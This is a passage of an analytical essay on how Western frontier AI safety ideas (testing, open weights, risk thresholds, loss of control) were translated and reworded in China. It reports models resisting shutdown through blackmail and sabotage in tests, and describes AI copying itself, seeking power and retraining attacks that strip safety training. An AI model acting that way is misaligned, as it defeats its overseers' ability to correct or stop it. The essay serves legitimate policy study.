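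The commentary also shows how much of the Western agenda an official Chinese author can now use. Hu asked for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and for new tests whenever a model gets a major update, new tools or wider permissions. Hu also said companies should protect model weights from theft and have a person confirm any action that affects money, important data or production equipment. Other proposals included incident-reporting systems and clear responsibility when companies train or test high-risk models. As background, Hu cited European Union rules, British independent testing and American work on evaluating frontier models. Western safety researchers have made most of these proposals, but Hu could draw on CAICT's own experiments as well as foreign documents, and nothing in the commentary indicates that Concordia AI was the source.

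### Tests and company promises

Tests of dangerous capabilities suit a bridging organization well, because engineers in both countries can run the same test and argue about the result. At Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai in 2024, Chris Meserole presented five recommendations for such tests. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, and Concordia AI included his advice in its English summary of the event:

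- Check that small changes in the wording of a prompt do not change the result.
- Think carefully about how much of an evaluation to publish.
- Test the whole system, including any filters and tools, as well as the model alone.
- Test how the system responds to attackers and to ordinary users.
- Measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it.

Marginal risk is the risk a chatbot adds beyond what people can already do without it. If a chatbot gives correct instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium, but a student could find the same instructions in ten minutes with a search engine, it adds little risk. It adds much more if it can also explain why the student's first three attempts failed. A Chinese official who thinks Westerners exaggerate the terrorist threat can accept this test without accepting their conclusion, and then look at the numbers.

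Company risk frameworks began as a British and American concern. Before the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) alongside the request. Concordia AI attended that summit, and its Chinese report on best practices covers the same subject. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, companies from several countries made formal commitments, including one Chinese company, Zhipu AI.

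According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary, the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 is strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments. Both sets of companies promised to have testers attack their models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety. The similarity is good evidence that the Chinese drafters knew the international text.

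Promises have been easier to transfer than the detailed plans that should follow. A risk framework commits a developer in advance to particular actions, such as holding back a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen. According to Labenz, the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had still not published such frameworks in the summer of 2026. His best guess is that companies and officials in China both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. If he is right, Concordia AI was sensible to write a general framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, because companies could then follow a text with some official standing.

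Emergency response has had less attention. Labenz and Tse discussed emergency preparedness as a possible area of US-China cooperation. It was already in a global AI governance plan released in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's conference. The plan also called for sharing information about threats. Any government could easily accept such a proposal because it resembles what ministries already do for floods and epidemics.

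### Concordia AI's position on open weights

Bringing the Western debate about open weights to China was harder, because Chinese companies have built much of their success on open release. The Western case for caution is that a developer cannot take weights back. Once people have downloaded a model, they can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot fix faults in their copies or cut off a dangerous user. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts that openness has done far more good than harm for most software, but argues that some highly capable models may soon pose such extreme risks that developers should not release the weights, at least at first. It suggests that developers look for other ways to share such models.

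Chinese officials have so far weighed the risks and benefits of open release differently. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of three leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, that Beijing saw no unacceptable risk in them. Open release has brought China users and goodwill abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

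The Chinese people Labenz met also gave him a technical reason. China regulates the services companies build on models but largely leaves the models themselves unregulated. The largest models need far more computing power than a laptop has, so a company that runs one for the public can monitor users and cut them off. Some officials and researchers also believe China could withdraw a dangerous model within its borders by ordering cloud companies to stop running it, removing it from download sites and perhaps finding secret operators by their electricity use.

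Labenz thought this argument had a serious gap. Other governments cannot recall a model, so one that China recalled at home would remain available everywhere else. A group in another country could use it to design a pathogen, and the disease could then spread to China. The point about laptops also applies less to an organized group, which could rent servers abroad.

Concordia AI took a position between these two. By spring 2024 it had co-written "Responsible Open-Sourcing of Foundation Models". The title takes open release as given and asks developers to do it with care, while the Western paper first asks whether they should do it at all. In September 2026 the newsletter published Gabriel Wagner's article "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?", and another issue that month covered the staged release of GLM-5.3. In October Concordia AI assured its readers that China's new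 export controls on AI were "not the end of open weight". These headlines suggest that it does not want to end open release, but it also keeps testing open models for biological risks. It appears to support open release on the condition that developers test and protect their models first.

Tse had worked on this question before he founded the organization. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release its early language models, including GPT-2. OpenAI published that model in stages over several months because it feared people would use the model to produce false news and spam. A staged release lets a developer watch for misuse of a weaker version before publishing a stronger one. That experience may be one reason Concordia AI treats releasing weights as a matter of degree.

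Chinese institutions have taken a similar position. The companies that signed the December 2024 pledge promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", and the 2025 governance plan called for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese-language report on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes open release as a form of cooperation that goes beyond competition and ends by calling for "responsible open-source AI". It acknowledges disputes over the risks, but is concerned with keeping open development going as well as making it safe. Concordia AI used the word "responsible" more than a year earlier, but the word is so common in writing about AI that it could have come from elsewhere.

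### Chips, pauses and timelines

Many Western safety advocates want governments to regulate AI through computing power. Under compute controls, for instance, a developer might need a license to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The United States also uses export controls to keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, and some Americans defend these as a safety measure that gives the leading laboratories time to be careful.

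A Beijing organization that promoted American export controls would be asking its clients to accept a disadvantage. It would also confirm some Chinese commentators' suspicion that Western politicians and executives use safety as a pretext to exclude China. Xie (谢, 2026), a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, made this argument in *中国AI威胁论*, a commentary on the "China AI threat theory" for a Chinese news portal. Xie described a loop in which talk of a Chinese threat justifies restrictions, which then make the threat seem more real. The commentary singled out Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose essay on AI risk had already appeared in Chinese. A translator who presents Amodei as an authority on loss of control must therefore expect some readers to know him as an opponent of China's progress.

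In the same commentary, Xie supports safety work, praising successive editions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and calling for the major AI countries to agree on common rules for military AI. So the political danger in translating Western work depends heavily on the subject. A test for biological risk applies equally to American and Chinese models, but an export control applies only to foreigners. Concordia AI does discuss export controls in English, but it is explaining them to a foreign audience rather than recommending a policy to Chinese officials. Tse talked about chips and American restrictions with Labenz, and the newsletter has analyzed China's own controls.

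The Western debate about slowing AI development has reached Chinese readers mostly through the press. In *末日警告还是恐惧营销？*, a September 2026 article for the business outlet Yicai, Lü Qian (吕, 2026) asked whether the latest warnings signaled doom or were "fear marketing". Lü reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a way to control the pace of development as models neared recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Lü also included opposing views, such as that of Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that safety worries are a reason to build faster. Lü concluded that without binding standards and international coordination, anyone who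 slows down alone gives the advantage to someone else.

Yicai published the case for a pause alongside the usual objection to it. That month, Concordia AI's newsletter covered "Pacing the Frontier", a heading that echoes the American discussion of a slower pace, but none of Concordia AI's reports is about a pause. China's government has rejected a slowdown, so few officials would be interested in a Chinese report that favored one.

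Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, often that of a human expert in most kinds of work. They dominate conversation among safety researchers in San Francisco, but according to Tse, as Labenz summarized his view in 2025, the Chinese AI community thinks about them less and cares more about practical uses. On his trip the next year, Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether people there had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by American forecasters in which a race between the United States and China produces superhuman AI within a few years. The professor said no and called it "too political". Labenz also asked whether, over lunch, colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The professor said they did not and wondered whether Americans really did. These answers came from a single unnamed person, and it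 is unclear from Labenz's account what "political" meant.

Forecasts are translated into Chinese when they concern a specific danger. Tsinghua published the London scientists' warning about cyberattacks, which gave a period of one year. Extinction is also discussed publicly in China. At a major Beijing conference in June 2024, the chief executive of the Chinese company Baichuan compared advanced AI's potential to wipe out humanity to that of nuclear bombs. By the summer of 2026, recursive self-improvement was on the program of Concordia AI's own forum. These ideas may simply have taken longer to seem practical in China.

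### Weighing the reasons for the choices

Ideas were translated or left out largely according to how well they fit Chinese priorities. Concordia AI focused mostly on risks that Chinese official bodies were already naming. TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, discussed biological and cyber misuse as well as loss of control. But it is unclear who influenced whom, because Concordia AI advises people who work on standards and may have helped some of these risks gain official recognition.

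Demand from partners favors the same ideas, since companies need tests and frameworks, and standards committees need definitions. If Concordia AI had only followed its customers, its Chinese publications would look much as they do now. This is hard to check because Concordia AI does not disclose its client list.

The staff's own views also matter. Before founding Concordia AI, Tse studied the governance of dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. The life sciences are a classic example. He and his colleagues also help write the Western agenda that they bring to China. Tse co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with 28 others, and Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They had probably concluded, independently of any ministry or client, that misuse and loss of control were the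 most important risks.

Concordia AI similarly calls controlling increasingly advanced AI systems a critical challenge of our time, and says it wants AI to be safe and "aligned with global interests". Surveillance falls mostly outside that purpose, because police can track people with cameras and face recognition far less advanced than frontier AI. Many Western groups that work on catastrophic risk also leave surveillance to civil liberties organizations.

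The omission of concentration of power is harder to explain this way. Western safety researchers increasingly worry that a government or a company could use advanced AI to take lasting control of a country, since it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. That danger comes from the most capable models, so it belongs to frontier safety as much as bioweapons do. In China, any serious discussion of it would raise questions about the Communist Party's hold on power. Political risk is the most likely reason Concordia AI has left it out, although no one there has said so, and its small staff may just not have got to it.

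A clash with China's development goals explains the absence of compute controls better than political risk does. Licensing very large training runs would give the Chinese state more power over AI companies, but it would also slow down companies that already have trouble getting chips. Concordia AI also publishes some findings that might embarrass Chinese industry. Its risk monitor ranks Chinese models below those of OpenAI and Anthropic on safety, and it publishes the results in Chinese on the open internet, as Labenz noted, without apparent difficulty.

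## How the ideas were worded to be acceptable in China

When Chinese writers put an AI risk, such as AI helping someone make a bioweapon, into a speech, a report or a standard, they usually use phrases that the Party and the government already use. The clearest examples come from universities, newspapers and state-backed laboratories rather than from Concordia AI, and many of the writers would have used this wording even if they had no foreign idea to present. These texts are good evidence of what wording is acceptable, but weak evidence that anyone chose it to bring Western research to China.

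### Development and security as a pair

Chinese policy documents often pair security with development, and writers on AI do the same. CGAIG, a governance center at Fudan University, released its Chinese-language report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* at WAIC on July 17, 2026. In it, Yao Xu and colleagues wrote that AI governance was entering a new stage of 发展与安全并重, "equal weight on development and security".

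The pairing makes safety hard to dismiss, because an official who endorses the phrase endorses both halves, but it does not give safety priority. Yao and colleagues also observed that governments were now emphasizing growth, that safety had become a less prominent topic, and that access to AI for poorer countries was becoming a higher priority.

The phrase can also change what people mean by governance. On July 7, 2024, the day after WAIC closed, a commentary in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2024) praised the conference for moving from development alone to 发展与治理并重, "equal weight on development and governance". The commentary listed false outputs, forgery, privacy and copyright as near-term risks. It then named balanced development as the urgent task for AI governance, so that poorer countries would not fall behind. A researcher hoping to discuss loss of control might have welcomed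 the new slogan, even though it was mostly about development.

### Bottom lines and red lines

"Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) is the Party's term for preparing for the worst and deciding in advance what must not happen. In their July 2026 report, Yao and colleagues called safety risks 必须守住的底线议题, "a bottom-line issue that must be held", and proposed "bottom-line governance" (底线治理). Countries would first agree on a short list of intolerable risks: highly autonomous systems going out of control, autonomous weapons misjudging a situation, and AI attacks on power grids, financial systems or satellites. They would then trace violations and hold someone responsible, to deter others. On matters such as jobs and privacy, each country could set its own rules under "flexible regulation".

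Frontier safety fits this way of thinking well, because an official only has to believe that loss of control would be intolerable, not that it is likely. Senior leaders have used similar language. Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that human control over AI was a red line, as Concordia AI noted in its review of that year. But a bottom line covers only disasters, so it gives an official little reason to care about a model whose safeguards against sharing dangerous information are somewhat weak but which has not yet helped anyone do harm.

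### Leaders and state documents first

Another July 2026 publication from the same Fudan center, CGAIG's *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), is an index of how countries govern AI. A quotation from Xi Jinping before the table of contents calls AI a potential 造福人类的国际公共产品, "international public good that benefits humanity". The introduction then discusses the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, and the urgency of governing it. Xi's sentence is about benefits and implies no view on AGI, but it places the subject under his authority before the index raises any concerns.

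Citing state documents can also make these ideas acceptable. In December 2025, CISS, the Tsinghua security center, published *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, a bilingual entry on the term "loss of control" (失控) by Li Qiang, a military law scholar who shares the premier's name. Li found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. Before proposing his own, he quoted TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on machines that might compete with people for control, so the alarming scenario came from an official committee rather than from him. Since July 2026, writers have also been able to cite Xi's call at WAIC for better safeguards against loss of control.

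### A public good under the United Nations

In economics, a public good is something that everyone can use without leaving less for others. Li Qiang built his speech at WAIC in July 2025 around AI as a public good, according to Geopolitechs (2025), and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Safety researchers have adapted the phrase, and in 2024 Shanghai AI Laboratory argued that AI *safety* is a global public good (人工智能安全作为全球公共产品), as Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) record in another Fudan report, on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence.

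Calling AI a public good implies that countries with advanced models and chips should share them, while calling AI safety a public good implies that developers should share tests, incident reports and methods for keeping models under control. A laboratory can share a test for biological risk and still have it, but it would lose any chips it gave away.

The United Nations often appears in the same texts. Yao and colleagues call it the "main channel" (主渠道) for AI governance, and in 2024 Wenhui Daily stressed that China had put forward its Global AI Governance Initiative "within the framework of the United Nations" (在联合国框架内). A proposal from a body that almost every country belongs to is harder to reject as an American scheme. Yao and colleagues are unusually frank about this advantage. They recommend turning safety tests, risk frameworks and incident reporting into public goods partly because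 these offer a way into cooperation that has "low political sensitivity" (低政治敏感性).

The wording has a practical drawback. A handful of companies in the United States and China build most of the models that worry safety researchers, and a UN process can produce wide agreement on principles without getting any of those companies to change how it tests its models.

### Warnings from senior Chinese scientists

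*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, May 2024) warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. Tsinghua's public policy school translated the whole text. Its Chinese introduction credits "three Turing Award winners" (三位图灵奖得主) with leading the work: Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton of Canada, and Andrew Yao (姚期智) of Tsinghua. The award is the highest in computer science. The introduction also gives the university positions of Yao and two other Tsinghua co-authors, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, listing three titles for Xue. Chinese readers therefore learn that Tsinghua professors helped write the paper before they reach its warning.

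Concordia AI (2024) made a similar choice in its English announcement of its forum at that year's WAIC, naming Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, before Bengio.

These scientists also speak publicly about AI risk. *Xinmin Evening News*, a Shanghai daily, reported that Yao described three kinds of risk at the opening of WAIC on July 4, 2024: larger versions of the problems the internet already causes, social upheaval such as unemployment, and 生存风险, "existential risk". He said scientists cared more about the first and the last. Raj Reddy, another Turing Award winner on the panel, thought researchers should concentrate on efficiency, and imagined a future in which everyone produced at least ten times as much.

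Yao's term also avoids a problem that worried Todd in 2018, when one Chinese version of "existential risk" looked almost like the title of *Resident Evil*. The newspaper's version uses the ordinary word for "risk" instead of the word for "crisis", so it looks much less like the game's title.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

The best-known Chinese formula for AI safety is the "AI-45° balance law" (AI-45°平衡律), which comes from Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. In a speech at the same opening session, he showed a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Under this principle, AI should in the long run develop roughly along a 45-degree line, so that every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety.

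If a model's capability rises from 10 to 40 while its safety rises from 10 to 20, it starts on the line and ends well below it. Zhou argued that AI as a whole was in this position, and described its development as having a limp. Capability was growing exponentially, while safety work such as guardrails, testing and attacks by friendly testers was scattered and usually came after the fact. He blamed the difference in investment, since safety had less talent, computing power, commercial drive and systematic research.

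The law allows short-term swings on both sides of the line, but AI "cannot stay below 45° for long" (不能长期低于45°). Nor can it stay above the line for long, because that would hold back development and industrial use. This second limit is the main reason the idea suits Beijing. Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* describes official policy as a "dual commitment" to innovation and security, and Zhou's line represents that commitment. Under the law, too much caution is a mistake, and a shortage of safety is a reason to spend more on research, which a state-backed laboratory would welcome. The law also let Zhou say in front of officials that the current balance was wrong.

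Zhou's proposed route to the line has three stages, which he named the "causal ladder" in honor of Judea Pearl, an American pioneer in the study of cause and effect. The first stage is broad alignment, mostly training models on human preferences. In the second, researchers intervene in a system to find out what causes its behavior. In the third, the AI can examine the effects and risks of its own actions. In 2024 Zhou thought most work was still at the first stage. Later that year, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), including Zhou, turned the idea into a research paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*.

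Zhou's speech also cited a Western open letter of May 2023, in which hundreds of scientists and public figures compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The English original called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". In the *Xinmin Evening News* account, the signatories want to guard against "risks brought by AI", with no mention of extinction. Either Zhou or the newspaper may have left it out.

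By 2026 the line had become the organizing idea of Chinese AI safety, according to The Cognitive Revolution's account of Labenz's trip. Labenz found the idea useful and thought China was visibly below the line, which the Chinese researchers he met did not much dispute. This helps bridging organizations, because they can offer a Western safety test as a way to get back to the line without asking anyone to slow down.

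The two axes, capability and safety, have no common unit, so nobody can measure the angle, and a company can claim to be on the line by choosing generous scores. An average safety score can also hide a critical failure. A model that resists 99 kinds of attack but helps with a pathogen might score well and still be too dangerous to release. Many Western safety researchers would therefore prefer fixed limits on particular abilities to a general slope.

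### One passage in English and Chinese

One passage in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the expert review to which Ng contributed, can be compared with its Chinese version. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, nominated experts to advise the report's writers, and Yao and Zhang were senior advisers. The UK government had issued a Chinese version of the 2025 edition's summary, so official Chinese wording already existed for some of the ideas.

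Fudan published its own summary of the new edition in February 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026). The rest of the title includes the phrase "Balance Between Risks and Opportunities", although the original concentrates on risks. Yuan also worked on Yao's July report, which repeats the original's findings about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and then discusses loss of control at more length.

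In the original, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control in a way that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. For this to happen, they write, the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The table compares their main points with the July version.

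| Original, February 2026 | Fudan's version, July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can reliably do programming tasks that take a person about half an hour | Same figure, with a success rate of 80 percent | Kept |
| The length of task that agents can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019 | The complexity of tasks doubles every seven months | Kept, with a change of measure |
| Some experts think human extinction is plausible | "Black swan" events may bring "major risks" to human society | Softened |
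| Other experts think such catastrophes are implausible | No counterpart in the passage | Dropped |
| Loss of control needs capability, harmful tendencies and opportunity | AI that surpasses people and evolves by itself may become impossible to control | Three conditions dropped |
| Definitions assume nothing about consciousness | The birth of AI consciousness is one of three possible "black swans" | Added |

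The Chinese version is milder about the worst outcome, but not throughout. Yao and colleagues leave out the skeptics, which makes loss of control look less disputed than it is. They also add, citing *Fortune* magazine, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 84 percent of test scenarios when it faced being shut down, and that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 percent of test runs.

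The omission of the three conditions matters most for policy. A regulator who knows them can act on any one of them by testing what a model can do, training it to behave better, or keeping it away from power grids and bank accounts. If loss of control is described as happening once AI becomes clever enough, the regulator has fewer options.

The added material on consciousness probably has a Chinese source. Framework 2.0, as the CISS glossary quotes it, has a heading on AI's "self-awareness" awakening and escaping human control. It says a sudden leap in intelligence "cannot be ruled out" (不排除), and Yao and colleagues use the same words about AI breaking out of its human-made limits. The phrase is common, so this is only a hint. But a university author could easily repeat a connection between loss of control and self-awareness that an official framework already makes.

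Yang Qingfeng's team at Fudan, writing in the same month, changed the original differently. In one passage they say the original focuses on technical defects of AGI, singling out models that state falsehoods convincingly. This makes a large review sound like a study of chatbot errors. It also replaces "general-purpose AI", the original's term for systems that people already use, with "AGI", which refers to systems of roughly human ability.

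Concordia AI's own framework stays closer to the Western idea. According to Yang and colleagues, it lists loss of control (失控风险) as one of four main types of risk, alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risk. This gives loss of control more prominence than Bengio and colleagues do, who place it under malfunctions. Yang and colleagues, who are Chinese scholars, think neither approach goes far enough. They believe experts can identify, measure and manage the risks of ordinary AI, but that superintelligence would change human life so deeply that nobody could define the limits of the danger or estimate its probability.

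### The censorship objection

The strongest objection to this careful wording is that it hides a real disagreement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville replied in his article for the China Media Project that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety includes things that people in freer societies would consider unsafe. Western lists of catastrophic risks include AI that helps authoritarian governments control information. If Colville is right, a foreign expert who praises China's work on AI *anquan*, which means both safety and security, may be praising work that adds to this risk.

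Colville's evidence goes beyond Taiwan, since the sample test questions also treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism. He asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's recommended some but also praised the government. Two of the scientists who gave input on the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer.

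More recent evidence supports this. The July 2026 study of political requirements in the standards for generative AI, by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, found that material departing from the Party's account counts as a "content security" risk. Companies restrict or remove it before anyone can publish it. *Chinese AI and Technological Control Becomes Increasingly Sophisticated* (2026), the main article in Human Rights in China's July digest, describes the study and adds a test of its own. The Chinese model Kimi K3 would not evaluate Xi Jinping or explain what happened in China on June 4, 1989, but it answered a question about Donald Trump in detail.

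A chatbot's refusals are weaker evidence than the standards themselves, because some models may refuse as a result of their training data, without any order from a regulator. The same digest cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some from outside China. The models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14 percent of those involving more permissive ones.

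The usual reply is that frontier risks and political content are separate matters. A test of whether a model can help grow a pathogen contains no questions about Taiwan, and a model could pass it however it handles political topics. A model could also refuse every question about June 4 and still explain how to make nerve gas. Labenz considered the suspicion that "loss of control" in Xi's speeches means social control, and judged it incomplete rather than wrong. Standards work gives the reply some support. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft list of possible standards that included loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

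### What the official wording supports

Framework 2.0 is guidance rather than a binding standard, but its wording is a fair test of both positions. The section on loss of control describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and seeks power. The warning about terrorists covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles. Western researchers worry about these same dangers, and making a chatbot more loyal to the Party would not remove them.

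The remedies are harder to separate because one filter can block both nerve-agent recipes and banned political opinions. Framework 2.0 defines "safety guardrails" as tools that check a model's inputs and outputs and block whatever breaks the rules, in order to keep content controllable, compliant and safe (可控性、合规性和安全性). The CISS glossary recommends these guardrails under the heading of loss of control, though a content filter would do little to stop a model from copying itself onto other servers.

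Another difficulty is that the glossary's proposed definition counts an AI system as out of control if people cannot supervise it effectively or if it fails to operate as they intended. A chatbot that criticizes the Party against its developer's wishes would therefore be out of control, though it would not be under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because the developer can still switch it off.

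So the reply holds for the risks themselves but only partly for the tools. If a Western researcher helps a Chinese company test whether its model can copy itself, the work has almost no use in censorship. But if the researcher helps build a better filter for dangerous questions, the company can quickly add political questions to it.

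## A Chinese risk framework and a public risk monitor

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a procedure that any developer of general-purpose models can use to find, measure and reduce catastrophic risks. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. The laboratory has published two rounds of model tests under the framework's name, and Concordia AI runs a separate public risk monitor. These are more useful to a company engineer than a translated essay because they come with tests, limits and instructions.

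The two partners have complementary strengths. Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing and the staff to test large models, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group at TC260. Concordia AI knows the foreign literature on risk management well, and Tse helped Ziosi and colleagues write their survey of the field's unsolved problems.

### Six stages and four kinds of risk

In November 2026 Concordia AI published a companion to version 2.0 with Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, keep the six stages of version 2.0 and adapt each one to models that anyone can download:

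1. Risk identification: describe how the model could cause serious harm.
2. Risk thresholds: decide in advance which outcomes are unacceptable and which signs should give early warning.
3. Risk analysis: test the model before and after release, and look for trouble even before training starts.
4. Risk evaluation: use the results to put the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Risk mitigation: add safeguards, then test again until the remaining risk is acceptable.
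6. Risk governance: make particular people responsible for all of this and check that they do it.

The website for Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks into four domains by the source of the threat. Misuse risks come from malicious outsiders. Loss-of-control risks come from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. They can be active, when AI systems work against the people overseeing them, or passive, when people gradually stop overseeing the systems. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgments, especially in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads faster than laws and institutions adapt, even if each model works as intended.

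### Red lines, yellow lines and the duties they trigger

Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early-warning indicators. A developer whose model reaches a yellow line must strengthen its safeguards before going further. The red lines in version 2.0 cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

Tse and colleagues use four considerations to judge how close an open-weight model is to a risk threshold. The deployment environment is where and under what rules people use the model. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. The enabling capability is what the model can do, especially any "bottleneck" skill the harm requires. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what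 society can absorb.

Tse and colleagues want developers to make an overall judgment, with no set formula, instead of passing or failing a model on each consideration. This lets developers take context into account. For example, a model that can design DNA sequences is less dangerous if the companies that make DNA to order check every customer's request. But it also gives a lot of leeway to a developer that wants to release its model, since two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Resilience is especially hard to apply to open weights, because people can download them in every country, including those where nobody checks DNA orders.

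Once a developer has chosen a zone, its duties are clearer. The table gives the general rule and the version for open weights.

| Zone | Frontier models in general | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard safety measures | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for harm through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and obtain authorization | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users or an online service while evaluation continues |
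| Red | Restrict deployment and, if necessary, development | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

### Biological misuse from the first stage to the last

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at biology and plans to offer it as an online service without releasing the weights.

At the identification stage, the company's staff consider who might misuse the model. One possibility is a small terrorist group with some equipment but little experience. Because the threat comes from outside the company, they classify it as misuse.

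Next, the staff look up the threshold. One biological red line in the 2025 version was "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The staff then ask which missing skill currently holds the group back. A model that supplies that skill could matter more than one that knows many textbook facts.

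The framework prescribes benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for the analysis. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could contribute to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench tests practical research tasks. Suppose the model does well on both and refuses most dangerous requests, but complies when users disguise them.

At the evaluation stage, the company puts the model in the yellow zone. To reduce the risk, it can use the measures that version 2.0 offers for this zone: checking customers' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where customers deploy the model. It then repeats the tests. If disguised requests still work, the model stays in the yellow zone and the company adds more safeguards.

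Governance covers the whole process. A risk committee or review board inside the company checks the staff's work and makes clear who is accountable for the release.

The hardest step is translating test scores into a zone. WMDP-Bio measures what a model knows, but the red line concerns what a person could do with the model's help. A group with excellent written instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

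### What changes for open weights

If the same company published the weights, it would lose almost all of its yellow-zone safeguards. It could not check the identities of people who downloaded the model or filter their questions. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

They also want developers to test the most harmful version that someone else could make from the model. They divide potential users into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. A professional team could remove the safeguards and republish the model, and ordinary users could then run it without special skills. The developer should imitate such an attack before release by retraining the model to be as harmful as possible and measuring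 what it can do.

The evidence that Tse and colleagues collected supports this caution. A small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Researchers have also broken methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge, sometimes by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material from the training data works better, since a user can't reactivate something the model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or connect the model to a search tool.

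A developer should also compare its model with what is already available. Under the companion framework, a model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. This spares small developers a lot of work. But each new release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tell developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

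The companion leaves out loss of control and systemic risks on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that open release makes them worse. This is debatable, since a developer whose model gets out of control cannot correct or withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded. Z.AI, which co-wrote the document, also benefits from open release. Tse and colleagues promise to add both risks if the evidence changes.

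### Western borrowings and Chinese changes

The evidence of borrowing is unusually direct for this field. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, the December 2024 paper based on Zhou's principle, Yang and colleagues wrote that their yellow line was meant to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. Models above the line would need stricter tests than the basic ones required below it. The framework included yellow lines seven months later.

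Anthropic's policy is a type of document that METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, first proposed in 2023. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the elements these documents share, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights from theft, limits on how people can use the model, and conditions for halting deployment. The Chinese framework has similar thresholds, limits on use and halting conditions.

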